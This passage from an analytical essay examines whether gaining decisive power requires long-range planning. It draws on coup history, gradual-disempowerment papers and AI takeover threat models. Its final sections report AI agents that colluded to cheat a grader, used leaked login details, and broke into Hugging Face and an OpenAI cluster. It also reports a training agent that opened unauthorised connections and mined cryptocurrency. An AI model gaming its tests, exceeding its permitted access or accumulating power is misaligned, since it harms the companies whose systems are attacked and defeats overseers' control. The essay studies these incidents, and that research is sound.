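People and other agents may also unite against an agent as its power becomes visible. If all of them unite, and power adds up, the agent needs more than half of all power to defeat them. If the coalition has only half of the power the agent lacks, the agent needs just over a third of all power. If the coalition has only a fifth, the agent needs just over a sixth. Coalitions are often incomplete because each potential member would prefer to leave the effort and danger to someone else.

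### When resistance grows with power

In the earlier example, each of the twenty steps carried a 1% risk of ruin, so the agent had an 82% chance of completing them all. But people may respond more strongly as the agent gains power. If their chance of stopping it rises by one percentage point per step, from 1% at the first to 20% at the last, the agent completes all twenty steps only about 10% of the time. The table compares this with two cases in which resistance weakens after the tenth step.

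| Chance of stopping the agent at each step | Completes ten steps | Completes twenty steps |
|---|---|---|
| Stays at 1% | 90% | 82% |
| Rises steadily from 1% to 20% | 57% | 10% |
| Rises to 10% over ten steps, then falls back from 10% to 1% | 57% | 32% |
| Rises to 10% over ten steps, then drops to zero | 57% | 57% |

The last three agents have the same record after ten steps but very different prospects. Their prospects depend on whether resistance keeps rising or the agent passes a point, as in Svolik's model, after which people can no longer stop it. *Democracy in Trouble* offers some evidence that leaders can fail before reaching that point. It examines five democracies that survived their leaders' attempts to gain more power, often because the leaders made critical errors.

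An agent that understood the rising risk would stop early. With the values from the earlier example, the first three steps are worth taking but the fourth isn't. A clean record is an even worse guide here than when the risk is fixed, because each new step is riskier than any the agent has survived.

If twenty agents each made an independent attempt with a 10% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 88%. That figure would fall if people learned from early failures, but not if they treated each one as an isolated, minor fault.

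### Losing control with no one trying to take it

In all of these models, someone is trying to gain power. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that humanity could permanently lose control even if no AI tried to take it. They begin by arguing that economies, states and cultures serve human interests as well as they do partly because people influence them deliberately, for example by voting or choosing what to buy. These systems also depend on human work and cooperation, which creates pressure to meet people's needs.

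AI could remove that dependence. About 60% of US economic output goes to pay for labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of output. If AI replaced most workers, they would by default lose that income, and businesses would have less reason to produce what those workers want. A company that insisted on human oversight might lose to competitors that handed decisions to faster AI systems.

States would face similar pressures. A government that raised most of its revenue from AI companies would depend less on its citizens. Kulveit and colleagues compare such a government to states that rely on oil revenue, which tend to be less responsive to their people. Soldiers and police can refuse orders or let a hated government fall, but automated forces might not.

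The paper also argues that an attempt to solve one of these problems can make another worse. If a government taxed AI companies and supported people who had lost their jobs, those people would depend on the state for their income and have less power over it, while the state would also need them less. Companies could also use their growing wealth to influence laws and public opinion in favour of more automation.

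In a milder version of this future, people stay rich but have little say in what happens. In a more extreme one, they can't afford basic resources such as land and energy. Each AI might do exactly what its user asked, so making individual systems obedient wouldn't be enough to prevent either outcome.

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) draws a related distinction between decisive and accumulative risks. A decisive risk comes from an abrupt, large-scale event, such as a takeover by a superintelligent AI, that causes extinction or an unrecoverable decline. An accumulative risk comes from many smaller disruptions that gradually weaken society until a triggering event causes an irreversible collapse.

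Her example is set in 2040. False information has made public debate nearly impossible, criminals exploit household devices, surveillance has undermined trust, and automation has eliminated almost 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Each problem makes the others harder to deal with. A shock that a healthier society could have survived might then bring down several systems at once.

Kasirzadeh's scenario ends with society breaking down, possibly leaving no one in control of much. By the end of the scenario by Kulveit and colleagues, companies and governments may work very efficiently but no longer serve people.

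Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that both accounts treat people as too passive and describe only feedback that makes problems worse, not feedback that slows them down. People who lose their jobs or their independence may organise against AI, as Hollywood writers did when they went on strike in 2023 and demanded rules on its use. Countries also differ in their laws and institutions, so people may not lose control everywhere at once. The European Union's protections for workers, for example, might soften the effects of automation.

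This makes a smooth decline less likely, but it doesn't show that people would keep control. Jedlička notes that the direct impact of the Luddites, English textile workers who broke machines in 1811 and 1812, was often short-lived. He also expects that people whose incomes depend on AI could form a powerful group to defend it. Kulveit and colleagues suggest that a state with advanced AI could predict and suppress resistance, though Jedlička considers their treatment of the subject too brief. Much may depend on whether people organise while businesses and governments still need their work.

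Whether gradual loss of control involves power-seeking depends on what companies, governments and AI systems are doing. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies gradual loss of control as unintentional and as the result of many agents' actions. An AI that sets prices because a manager told it to isn't seeking power, even if thousands of such systems end up running the economy. A company that automates its work to gain money and influence is seeking power in the ordinary sense, and so is an AI that keeps asking for a larger budget, even if neither plans to disempower humanity.

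People could also lose control without anyone gaining decisive power. If thousands of competing companies and AI systems together made human choices irrelevant, each of them might still be easy for the others to stop. Gradual disempowerment is therefore one way a catastrophe might happen without a long plan, but it isn't evidence that a single agent could reach decisive power through small gains.

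## Improvised and planned seizures of power in history

People have taken control of cities and countries with detailed plans, with hasty ones and apparently with none. Whether a seizure of power looks planned depends partly on how far back the account begins. A president who closes parliament may prepare for only a few weeks, but he starts with an office that took years to win and an army that usually obeys him. The table therefore gives each actor's position before the seizure as well as how old the plan was.

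| Case | How long a specific plan existed | Position beforehand | What they improvised | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Louis-Napoléon, France, 1851 | Months | Elected president | Little | Became emperor a year later |
| German officers, July 1944 | Nearly a year | Important army posts | Their response when Hitler survived | Collapsed within a day |
| Sieyès and Bonaparte, France, 1799 | Weeks | A member of the government and a famous general | Using troops to clear a chamber | Bonaparte took over the government |
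| Bolsheviks, Russia, 1917 | About two weeks, with no date set | Control of the capital's soviet and support in its garrison | Timing and justification | Took power, then won a civil war |
| Cosimo de' Medici, Florence, 1434 | No known plan until shortly before | Rich banker at the centre of a party | Nearly everything | His family dominated Florence for three centuries |
| Fujimori, Peru, 1992 | Unclear | Elected president | His route to the presidency | Ruled until 2000 |
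| Cortés, Mexico, 1519–1521 | Disputed | Commander of about 500 men | Alliances and much of the strategy | The Aztec capital fell |

### Two planned coups

Louis-Napoléon Bonaparte, a nephew of the first Napoleon, won France's presidential election in 1848. The constitution barred him from a second consecutive term, and in July 1851 the National Assembly failed to pass an amendment that would have let him run for one. He and a few associates prepared a coup for September, then postponed it while he put reliable men in charge of the army and the Paris police. Before dawn on 2 December, police arrested leading opponents, troops occupied the city, and posters announced that the Assembly was dissolved.

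This plan needed secrecy and several steps in the right order, as the argument from depth implies. But the critical steps took only hours, and soldiers and police carried them out through the usual chain of command. Louis-Napoléon had attempted coups in 1836 and 1840, when he held no office and had few followers, and both failed almost at once. As president, he could choose the ministers who gave the orders.

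The German officers who tried to overthrow Hitler in July 1944 also planned carefully. They adapted an official plan for putting down unrest to make their orders look genuine. Orbach (2017), in *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups*, explains that both the plotters and their opponents thought soldiers wouldn't follow the plotters while Hitler was alive. For a few hours after the bomb meant to kill him went off, nobody was sure whether he had survived, and many officers believed assurances that the whole army had joined the coup. But the plotters failed to capture the radio stations. Once the propaganda minister, Joseph Goebbels, announced that Hitler was alive, even some of their supporters deserted them.

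Nearly every later step of the plot depended on Hitler's death, so preparing those steps carefully couldn't save it once he survived. Such dependence between steps makes long plans hard to devise and easy to ruin.

### Plans that changed on the day

In 1799, Emmanuel-Joseph Sieyès, one of the five Directors who governed France, wanted a new constitution and needed a general to support him. The general he had in mind, Joubert, died in battle in August. Napoleon Bonaparte returned from Egypt in October, and within about a month he and Sieyès were ready to act. They planned to frighten the legislature with talk of a conspiracy, move it out of Paris and have it vote for the change.

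On the second day, the deputies resisted. Bonaparte spoke badly, and members of the lower chamber shouted for him to be outlawed. His brother Lucien, who presided over that chamber, told the soldiers outside that armed deputies were threatening the rest, and the soldiers cleared the hall. Sieyès had been planning for longer, but Bonaparte had the army's support, outmanoeuvred him in the negotiations over the constitution, and ended up with the power.

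The Bolsheviks had a clear aim in October 1917 but no settled plan for achieving it. Their Central Committee voted for an armed uprising about two weeks before the party seized power, but didn't choose a date. In *The Bolsheviks Come to Power* (1976), the historian Alexander Rabinowitch argued that the party succeeded partly because it was flexible and responded to the mood of workers and soldiers. Many of its leaders resisted Lenin's demands for an immediate attack because they thought it would lose them support.

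The Bolsheviks worked through a committee of the Petrograd Soviet, the capital's council of workers' and soldiers' deputies. The committee won over much of the garrison in the name of defending the revolution. When the government closed Bolshevik newspapers, the committee could present its next moves as self-defence, and within two days its forces held the capital. The party needed an organisation and armed supporters who could take advantage of the government's mistake, but it didn't need to predict that mistake.

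### Cosimo de' Medici and robust action

Cosimo de' Medici came to dominate Florence without holding public office for long or explaining what he wanted. Padgett and Ansell (1993), in *Robust Action and the Rise of the Medici, 1400-1434*, studied the marriages, business ties, loans and friendships between the city's leading families to find out how. They argue that he had no grand design, and that a party formed around him before he realised what it could do.

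After a workers' revolt in 1378, Florence's old families regained power and refused to marry into families that had sided with the rebels, including the Medici. The old families also married into many of the families living near the Medici, so the Medici had to look for partners elsewhere in the city, often among other outcasts. All four Medici marriages in the data from the early 1430s were with families from a single district that the ruling families had neglected.

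The party's other supporters came to the Medici because of a tax crisis. Wars between 1424 and 1433 led to taxes so heavy that they put family fortunes at risk. Merchants from newer families wanted patrons who could help them avoid ruinous assessments. The ruling families had united against these newcomers, but the Medici were free to help them. The first evidence of coordinated election manipulation by the Medici dates from 1427, just after the merchants' requests for help surged.

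Cosimo also lent money to the city through his family's bank. The loans paid above-average returns, so he may have made money while his rivals faced ruin, and afterwards he looked like the city's financial saviour. He could see the benefit of a profitable loan or a grateful neighbour without having a plan to take over Florence.

Cosimo de' Medici's rivals exiled him from Florence in 1433. He had expected this and had already moved much of his wealth out of the city. The following year, the lottery that filled public offices happened to select many of his supporters. The rival leader Rinaldo Albizzi called out troops to seize the government, but too few of his allies came. Previously neutral citizens joined the calls for Cosimo's return.

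Padgett and Ansell can infer that Cosimo de' Medici had a goal of taking over the Florentine state only from the point when his choices had narrowed to that or exile. They describe the city's families as acting with "boundedly rational local action", because each saw the network only from its own position. Cosimo practised what they call robust action, doing things that made sense from several points of view and kept his options open. Newer families saw him as their champion, while his patrician in-laws could assume that he was only using the newcomers, and the two groups distrusted each other too much to share their impressions of him.

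Cosimo de' Medici might have left much the same record if he had planned in secret. He often acted through deputies, and one contemporary described him as a man who disguised everything. Machiavelli, writing almost a century later, credited him with deep and ruthless schemes. Padgett and Ansell leave open how much he intended.

The marriage data are better evidence than Cosimo's silence, because his rivals' choices explain much of the marriage pattern. Even if he had wanted to rule Florence from the start, he could hardly have planned the tax crisis, the lottery result or Albizzi's failure to raise enough troops. Money alone doesn't explain his success either, because the Alberti had been the pope's main bankers before the Medici, and the ruling families had exiled them.

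Cosimo's opponents had some warning. According to Machiavelli, the statesman Niccolò da Uzzano argued that letting Cosimo's father gain influence was dangerous, because such problems were easy to stop early and hard to stop later. His colleagues ignored him, partly because they envied his reputation. Like the allies in Svolik's model of dictatorship, they had to decide whether to act while the evidence was still weak.

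### Fujimori's unplanned route to office

Alberto Fujimori was a little-known university rector when he ran for president of Peru in 1990. In *How Democracies Die* (2018), political scientists Steven Levitsky and Daniel Ziblatt write that he had hoped for a senate seat and entered the presidential race for publicity. He won, but his party had few seats in Congress. After nearly two years of conflict with other politicians, he closed Congress in April 1992 with the army's support. This was a self-coup, in which a leader already in office illegally seizes more power.

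Levitsky and Ziblatt conclude that democracy can break down without a blueprint. Alberto Fujimori's example in Peru supports this more clearly for how he became president than for how he closed Congress, since a self-coup needs at least some preparation. Peruvian officers had drafted plans for authoritarian rule before he took office, though it is unclear how closely he followed them. A leader who never drew up a plan may still be able to use one that other people supply.

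### Cortés and the conquistadors

Kokotajlo (2020) used the early European conquests in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* to argue that a small force can defeat far larger powers without an overwhelming advantage. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men. Francisco Pizarro reached Inca territory in 1532 with 168 soldiers and captured the emperor. The Portuguese commander Afonso de Albuquerque helped devise a plan in 1506 to seize the main trading ports of the Indian Ocean and, according to Kokotajlo, completed it by 1513.

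Kokotajlo attributes their success to somewhat better technology, cunning, and experience of similar conquests. He infers that an AI might not need to be vastly superior to its opponents, particularly if it could recruit some people against others.

He denied that he had cherry-picked his cases. All three men came from the same small part of the world within a few decades, and he had predicted a third example before he found Afonso. He also considered the objection that disease explained the Spanish victories. He first limited his conclusion to times of chaos, but dropped that limit after reading three long histories.

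His account gives some support to both planning and improvisation. He credits the conquistadors with extremely ambitious long-term plans that worked, but also says they invaded places they knew little about and learned as they went. Afonso is the clearest example of a planner. The extent of Cortés's planning is disputed.

*When Montezuma Met Cortés* (2018), by the historian Matthew Restall, challenged the usual story of the Spanish conquest of the Aztecs. According to a review in The New York Review of Books, the governor of Cuba chose Cortés to lead a voyage of exploration, then withdrew his permission before the ships left. Cortés went anyway, and the voyage eventually became a conquest. By Restall's count, Spaniards were about one in 200 of the soldiers who later attacked the Aztecs. Between 2,600 and 3,000 Spaniards arrived during the war, and about two thirds of them died.

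Restall also doubts that Cortés was in charge. In a review that shares the book's title, *When Montezuma Met Cortés*, the historian Cañizares-Esguerra explains that Restall credits the key decisions to the other Spanish captains and to the Tlaxcalans, local enemies of the Aztecs, who chose the route to the capital and planned a massacre in Cholula on the way. Cortés later told the Spanish king that the massacre had been a precaution against treachery. The supposed strategy of entering the capital and ruling through a captive emperor also comes from his letters. Lyons, reviewing the same book, writes that Cortés ran one of history's most successful campaigns of self-promotion.

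Restall may have overstated his case. The New York Review of Books objects that he ignored testimony, some of it from people trying to discredit Cortés, that the emperor Montezuma accepted some kind of allegiance to the Spanish king. Times Higher Education's *Heroics of social climbing cowboys* disputes his view that the conquistadors were ordinary adventurers who got lucky, noting that many came from a region where young men grew up riding and handling weapons.

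The size of the alliance is less controversial. Kokotajlo himself says Cortés had about 1,000 Spanish soldiers and at least 80,000 indigenous allies in the final assault. The case therefore suggests that a small group can join a conflict between others and end up more powerful than its allies, but it is poor evidence that 500 men could defeat an empire by themselves.

Spanish control also grew slowly after the Aztec capital fell in 1521. The Spanish had too few people to govern Mexico, so indigenous nobles continued to run the cities. Over the next eighty years, epidemics and forced labour killed about 90% of the indigenous population while settlers kept arriving, and the nobles gradually became irrelevant. Cortés could not have planned most of this in 1519.

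### Hitler's aims and methods

Historians have had a similar dispute about Hitler. In *Hitler: A Study in Tyranny* (1952), Alan Bullock portrayed him as an opportunist who wanted power above all. A. J. P. Taylor went further in *The Origins of the Second World War* (1961), arguing that Hitler had no timetable for war and mostly used opportunities that other leaders gave him. Critics such as Hugh Trevor-Roper replied that Hitler had set out his main aims, including conquest in eastern Europe, in the 1920s and later acted on them. Bullock came to think that Hitler combined consistent aims with opportunistic methods.

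Hitler's rise to power fits Alan Bullock's later view that he had consistent aims but was opportunistic about how to achieve them. In November 1923, Hitler tried to seize power in Munich with a plan only a few days old. He forced three Bavarian leaders at gunpoint to promise their support, but they turned against him once they were free, and police stopped his march the next day. He then tried to win power through elections.

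In January 1933, conservative politicians persuaded the president to make Hitler chancellor because they expected to control him. Four weeks later, someone set fire to the parliament building. Most historians think the Nazis didn't start the fire, but Hitler used it to suspend civil liberties the next day. He had wanted dictatorial power for years without knowing what opportunity would let him take it.

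Ian Kershaw adds in his biography that Hitler didn't have to work out every step himself. Officials competed to guess what he wanted and proposed measures they thought would please him. One official called this "working towards the Führer". Padgett and Ansell describe a milder version in Florence, where people tried to infer and serve Cosimo's interests. Leaders with helpers like these need less foresight because other people do much of the planning.

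### How often coups succeed

Coups provide more systematic evidence than famous individuals do. The political scientists Powell and Thyne keep a record of coup attempts around the world since 1950, last updated in August 2026. About half of the attempts succeeded. *Why African Publics Turn to Military Coups* (Yekple and Mitkov, 2026) uses the same data and counts 112 coup attempts and 111 successful coups in Africa, where "attempts" appears to mean failed attempts.

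That rate doesn't apply to everyone who wants to seize power. Powell and Thyne count only attempts by the military or other elites within the state, so the plotters already have useful positions. They also count a coup as successful if the plotters hold power for just seven days, which is very far from decisive power. Their definition also leaves out most of the cases in the table. Fujimori's, for example, doesn't count because a coup must target the sitting leader, and he already held that position.

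The success rate of coups falls if it includes plots that never became attempts. The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project* lists 472 successful coups, 408 failed attempts and 281 conspiracies between 1945 and early 2026. Successes make up 54% of attempted coups, but 41% of all events. If another 1,000 conspiracies had collapsed without leaving a record, the success rate would be 22%.

### Coups as coordination games

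A coup depends heavily on what soldiers expect one another to do. In *Seizing Power*, Singh studied 471 coup attempts from 1950 to 2000 and drew on 300 hours of interviews with participants. He describes a coup as a coordination game, in which each person has a reason to do what they think others will do. Good Authority's *Anyone planning a coup should read this first* contrasts this view with treating a coup as a battle, which the stronger side wins, or as an election, which the more popular side wins.

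Suppose being on the winning side is worth 1 to an officer and being on the losing side is worth −1. Backing the side they prefer adds 0.4, whoever wins. An officer who prefers the government should still join the rebels if they think the rebels have more than a 60% chance of winning. For an officer who prefers the rebels, the threshold is 40%.

If the losers face execution, losing might be worth −9 instead. The two thresholds then move to 52% and 48%, so personal preferences hardly matter. A rumour that raised everyone's estimate of the rebels' chances from 45% to 55% would change both officers' choices. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power* notes that real officers find it hard to tell whether a coup is succeeding, and that choosing the wrong side is very dangerous.

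A good coup plan can be short. The plotters capture the main broadcasting station, announce that nearly the whole army has joined them and play down any resistance. Singh calls this "making a fact", according to Australian Outlook. If enough officers believe the announcement, it becomes true, and the plotters don't need to work out how to defeat every unit because most will join or stand aside.

The same process can defeat a stronger side. Orbach describes Singh's account of the failed Soviet coup of 1991, in which the plotters had much more military power than Boris Yeltsin's supporters. Yeltsin's side convinced people that soldiers were deserting the plotters in large numbers. The plotters began to doubt that their troops would obey and called off an attack on the parliament.

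A short plan still needs the right people to carry it out. Singh found that coups are more likely to succeed when their leaders have higher ranks, because senior officers can use their connections to make success look certain. A revolt in Japan in February 1936 lacked such leaders. Junior officers used more than a thousand soldiers to occupy much of central Tokyo and assassinated several leaders, but after the first wave of violence they became timid in front of senior officers. The emperor ordered the army to put down the revolt, which ended within days.

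Orbach thinks Singh underrates ideology and civilians. Japanese officers considered the emperor divine, so once he condemned the revolt, no announcement could convince them it would succeed. Singh's sample starts in 1950, and seven of the eight coups he studied closely took place in Ghana. In Turkey in 2016, rebels captured a major television station, as they should according to his theory. But President Erdoğan escaped and spoke to the country through an aide's phone, and crowds surrounded the rebels' tanks. Controlling one station is much less useful when people have many other sources of news.

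These findings weaken the premise that plotters must work out dozens of steps in advance to seize power. They don't show that planning is useless, since success rates don't measure how long the plotters had prepared. Even a coup that a general plans in a week may depend on a rank that took him thirty years to reach.

### Why famous cases can mislead

History books record far more people who gained power than people who made vague attempts and failed. Suppose 1,000 ambitious people improvise, each with a 1% chance of success, and 20 people plan carefully, each with a 30% chance. On average, ten improvisers and six planners would succeed. Most of the rulers in the history books would then be improvisers, even though each planner was 30 times as likely to succeed.

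Failed planners are also easier to find than failed improvisers. A plot leaves behind letters, orders and confessions, and a trial may preserve them. A banker who spent forty years making useful friends but never gained control of his city looks like any other banker in the records. The Alberti failed, and there may have been many others like them. To estimate how often Cosimo's approach worked, historians would need to count every such family, in Florence and elsewhere.

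The records also distort how much was planned. Winners may claim they intended everything, as Cortés did in his letters, or hide their intentions to look like reluctant servants of the public. Historians who know the ending can mistake a series of separate decisions for steps in one plan. Others may give too much weight to the absence of a written plan, since conspirators have good reasons not to write things down.

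The cases can still settle whether seizing power always requires a long, elaborate plan, because one counterexample is enough to refute that claim. If Padgett and Ansell are even roughly right about Cosimo, someone can gain control of a state without having planned it from the beginning. The Bolsheviks and Hitler show that people with a general aim can leave the method and timing open until late. These cases don't show how likely such an approach is to work.

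The improvisers also began their final moves from strong positions. Bonaparte had a military reputation, the Bolsheviks' party had existed for years, and Fujimori was already president. In the earlier example with 30 steps and ten options at each, someone who has already completed 27 steps for other reasons has only 1,000 sequences left to check. The last part of a takeover can therefore be easy to plan even if nobody could have planned all of it.

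### What carries over to AI agents

An AI agent might likewise gain access, money and trust through ordinary work, and consider a takeover only once few steps remain. Looking for an elaborate plan early on could then miss the danger, because no plan would exist yet. Like Cosimo's rivals, people would have to judge whether the agent's position was becoming dangerous without knowing what it wanted.

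Coordination matters for AI too. Kokotajlo suggests that a takeover might begin as a conflict between two groups of people, one of which had AI advisers, and end with the advisers as the real rulers. Such an AI could take over without defeating everyone, but it would need enough people to believe that its side was going to win. Skill at persuasion could help with that. However, officers follow a general partly because of his rank, and an AI has no comparable authority unless people give it some. People might also unite more readily against a machine than against a familiar politician.

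AI agents may also have less time than the Medici, who made their alliances over decades and whose family could continue when one member died. Companies often replace AI models within months, so an agent's influence may disappear unless its successor inherits its accounts, contacts and aims. But an agent that can run many copies of itself might build relationships with thousands of people at once.

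Many of these men also recovered from serious failures. Louis-Napoléon won the presidency after two failed coups, Hitler became chancellor less than ten years after his failed putsch in Munich, and Cortés returned with a larger force after the Aztecs drove him out of their capital. An AI agent would be less likely to get a second chance, because people could shut down every copy under their control or retrain the model.

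Taking over a state is also a much smaller achievement than gaining decisive power. Louis-Napoléon lost his throne after Prussia defeated him in 1870, and Fujimori fled to Japan in 2000. Other countries and domestic opponents could still stop them, and no ruler in history has overcome all such opposition.

Developers can keep logs of every run of an AI agent, including those in which the agent looked for extra access and failed or never looked at all. They can therefore calculate how often agents try to gain power. Historians can't do the same for bankers and officers, because they can't count the ambitious ones who left no trace.

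## What AI agents have taken without being asked

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody had told them to, and their tasks didn't involve the company. The agents left a record of their reasoning at nearly every step.

OpenAI gave its own account in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Wijk and Cotra of METR and Greenblatt of Redwood Research studied the agents' messages and about 1,300 transcripts in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They had six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, to sort the material, so their counts are approximate.

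### How a request for help became an attack

The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks. In each one, an agent must use a particular flaw in a piece of software to retrieve a hidden string of text. OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on these tasks and meant each to work alone, without internet access. Most of the agents that took part in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release.

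One agent concluded that its task was impossible. It had noticed other agents using the same internal software service, so it left a message there asking for ideas. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted nearly 1,200 messages.

The agents then pooled their work and soon had a way to produce the answer to any task without solving it. But they had read a paper about the test and believed that a grader would also check how they got the answer, so they began looking for a general way to fool the grader. About ten hours after the message board appeared, another agent arrived with the same impossible task and a much larger budget. The first agent gave it a file of notes, and the new agent started handing out work.

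On 9 July, the first agent noticed a restricted dataset on Hugging Face that might contain clues and asked whether anyone had login details. The next day, another agent found login details exposed on the internet and shared them. Agents spent much of that day trying to open accounts and requesting access to private datasets, with mixed results.

Early on 11 July, the agent that had found the login details discovered a weakness that exposed data on Hugging Face's servers. Hundreds of agents dropped other projects to join in. By the afternoon they could run their own code on the company's servers, and they spread through its systems overnight.

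Many of the agents stopped at the same moment early on 12 July, probably because something outside their control shut them down. Hugging Face locked out the rest the next day. Agents also attacked OpenAI's own systems, and on 19 July they gained administrator access to a research cluster. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity that day and began stopping the tests.

Between 8 and 13 July, about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

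Each decision in the attack had a reason that the agents could see at the time: the first agent was stuck, others had ideas, a dataset might hold clues, and a login might open it. Someone who saw only the result might infer an elaborate plan, but an agent planning the attack from the start would have had to foresee the exposed login details, the weakness in the servers and the arrival of hundreds of helpers. The attack is strong evidence that agents can gain access through a series of short steps.

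Having many agents made up for a lack of foresight. If each of 1,200 agents has only a one in 1,000 chance of finding a way into a system, there is a 70% chance that at least one of them will. If that agent shares its discovery, the others can use the same way in.

The incident is much weaker evidence that such steps lead to decisive power. Hugging Face cancelled the stolen logins, OpenAI stopped the runs, and within days the agents had lost what they had gained.

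### What the agents wanted

Before the incident, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks. Those tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents were more than 40 times as likely to discuss a given unsolved task as one the models had solved.

Wijk and colleagues had an AI system classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during the busiest hour. An agent could have several motives.

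| Motive | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the grader, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login details in general | 66 |
| Exploring whatever turned up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the software they had to exploit | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The investigators didn't have time to check these labels in detail. The same system labeled the main motive as understanding the grader for about 60 of the agents, and as finding solutions or records for about 30.

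These figures suggest the attack was a failed shortcut to a score. OpenAI calls attempts to cheat on the tasks a primary driver of the incident. The agent that had been assigning work hoped Hugging Face's systems were connected to the test, and it seemed to lose interest when its helpers found no connection. An agent seeking power in general would have had reason to value the access anyway.

But instrumental convergence is about power as a means to other goals, and a test score is such a goal. An agent is seeking power when it wants access that might help with many purposes, such as when it collects logins because they may be useful later. It is barely seeking power when it uses a login to look for one dataset. Of the 100 agents, 66 had a motive roughly of the first kind.

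OpenAI also found that some agents stopped reasoning about their own tasks and began to pursue access, information and login details that might be useful to the group. Agents started by looking for a shortcut to pass the test, and for some this grew into power-seeking, as they came to treat access as worth having in general.

None of this was a bid for decisive power. The agents often thought about how to get past automated checks, but the investigators found only rare and weak signs of them trying to hide from people. A takeover plan would presumably have needed much more secrecy.

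### Why so few agents held back

The argument for restraint assumes that an agent has a reasonably good honest option that it could lose by cheating. An agent with an impossible task had almost no such option, so even a small chance of success could make cheating worthwhile.

Giving agents credit for admitting that they are stuck would reduce the incentive to cheat. If correctly reporting an impossible task scored 0.3, passing scored 1 and a failed attempt to cheat scored 0, cheating would have to work more than 30% of the time to be the better choice. OpenAI is expanding its use of training that rewards models for recognising broken tasks, asking for clarification or stopping safely.

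The agents also misjudged the payoff, a possibility that the argument for restraint leaves open for limited agents. Because OpenAI's version of the test didn't check how they had found the answer, they could have passed by submitting what they had worked out within hours of setting up the message board. Some instead continued the attack for days, which didn't improve their scores.

Of the 533 agents active on the message board as the attack grew, more than 90% joined it. A few refused on ethical grounds, including one that called the activity "clearly unethical". Another agent proposed emailing a dataset's owner to ask for access, but dropped the idea when a second agent called it manipulative. More often, agents recognised that the attack was outside their task and carried on. One reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

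The 90% figure applies to agents that had already found the message board, mostly because they were stuck. If OpenAI started 20,000 agents, only about 6% used the board and 3.5% joined the attack. Many of the other 94% probably never had the opportunity, so these percentages aren't evidence that they showed restraint.

The same model can also behave very differently depending on the setting. OpenAI later built a test of how often a model compromises computer systems while working on ExploitGym. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and software that ChatGPT normally uses.

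### Planning that appeared along the way

The agent that took over the notes sent hundreds of assignments to other agents, about a tenth of all assignments on the board while it was active. It divided the problem of fooling the grader into several approaches and assigned agents to each, and those agents often passed parts of the work on to others. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work that originated with the first agent. Because the planning was hierarchical and spread across many agents, no single agent had to work out all the details.

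An experiment on the grading process could ruin the run of the agent that tried it, so the coordinator had other agents recruit volunteers, often ones with little budget left. One recruit hesitated but agreed after hearing that the result could help hundreds of other agents.

A short-range planner that cared only about its own score would have refused to take part in such experiments. But many of the volunteers believed they had already ruined their chances of passing, so they had little to lose. Agents that still had a good chance sometimes chose not to take part. The agent that first proposed these experiments weighed the odds in the way the argument for restraint describes and cancelled its own, because it estimated a chance of under 5% that the experiment would help and a risk of perhaps over 20% that it would ruin the agent's task.

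The group was poorly coordinated. Agents duplicated one another's work, ignored requests to wait and sometimes overwrote files that others needed. One announced a risky step and gave the rest about 40 seconds to object. Subgoals can interfere with one another even when each has its own agent, and the agents had to invent rules for claiming a job or pausing shared work.

The attack on Hugging Face was led by other agents than the coordinator that organised the research on the grader, including the agent that first ran code on the company's servers. They divided the work among themselves after finding a way in. The argument from depth assumes that an agent needs a plan before it can make progress. Here, the agents' progress gave them a reason to plan, and the steps left to plan were fairly short.

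Training may have prepared the agents for this. An agent sent the first known message to other agents on the internal service on 12 May, during a training run. OpenAI later reviewed a run that contributed to the research model and found that agents increasingly searched for hidden files and tested the limits of their tools, and that training reinforced this behaviour. Unauthorised messages between agents also became more common, probably because OpenAI had trained agents to work in teams on other tasks.

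This resembles the reinforced habit of seeking resources that Arbital describes, and it supports the view that power-seeking can begin without foresight. But the agents reasoned a good deal once they were stuck, and those that reasoned the most contributed most to the incident.

### Cryptocurrency mining during training

A coding agent called ROME took something with a less obvious use. *Let It Flow* (2025) describes how ROME's developers trained it with reinforcement learning while it ran code on cloud servers. Alibaba Cloud's firewall reported suspicious traffic from those servers. The developers first suspected a faulty setting or an intruder, but the alerts recurred over several runs and coincided with times when the agent was using tools and running code.

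The agent tried to reach parts of the internal network, opened an unauthorised connection to an outside computer, and used processors meant for training to mine cryptocurrency. It wasn't prompted to open the connection or mine cryptocurrency, and its tasks didn't require either.

The developers call these events "instrumental side effects" of an agent using tools on its own while reinforcement learning shapes its behaviour. "Instrumental" and "side effect" suggest different explanations, since an instrumental step serves a goal, while a side effect is something the agent wasn't aiming for. The evidence shows that the agent took these steps without instructions and that this wasn't a single accident, but it doesn't show what purpose the mining served, if any.

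The account of the incident doesn't include the agent's reasons for mining. The agent might have treated money as useful for almost any goal, as instrumental convergence predicts. But mined coins would help it fix a program only if it could spend them on something useful for that task, and the account gives no evidence that it could.

The agent might also have been copying the many online accounts of people who break into cloud servers and mine cryptocurrency, since a model trained on such text might repeat those steps when it has a server to work with. Or reinforcement could have strengthened the behaviour by accident, if the agent happened to mine during attempts that succeeded. Figures on how often the agent mined, and whether it mined more after successful attempts, would help to separate these explanations.

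Whatever the explanation, the agent didn't need a long plan, because setting up a mining program takes a few familiar steps. The ROME case therefore supports the claim that agents can take resources without much planning. It gives less support to the claim that they do so because it benefits them immediately, since nobody has identified a benefit to the agent.

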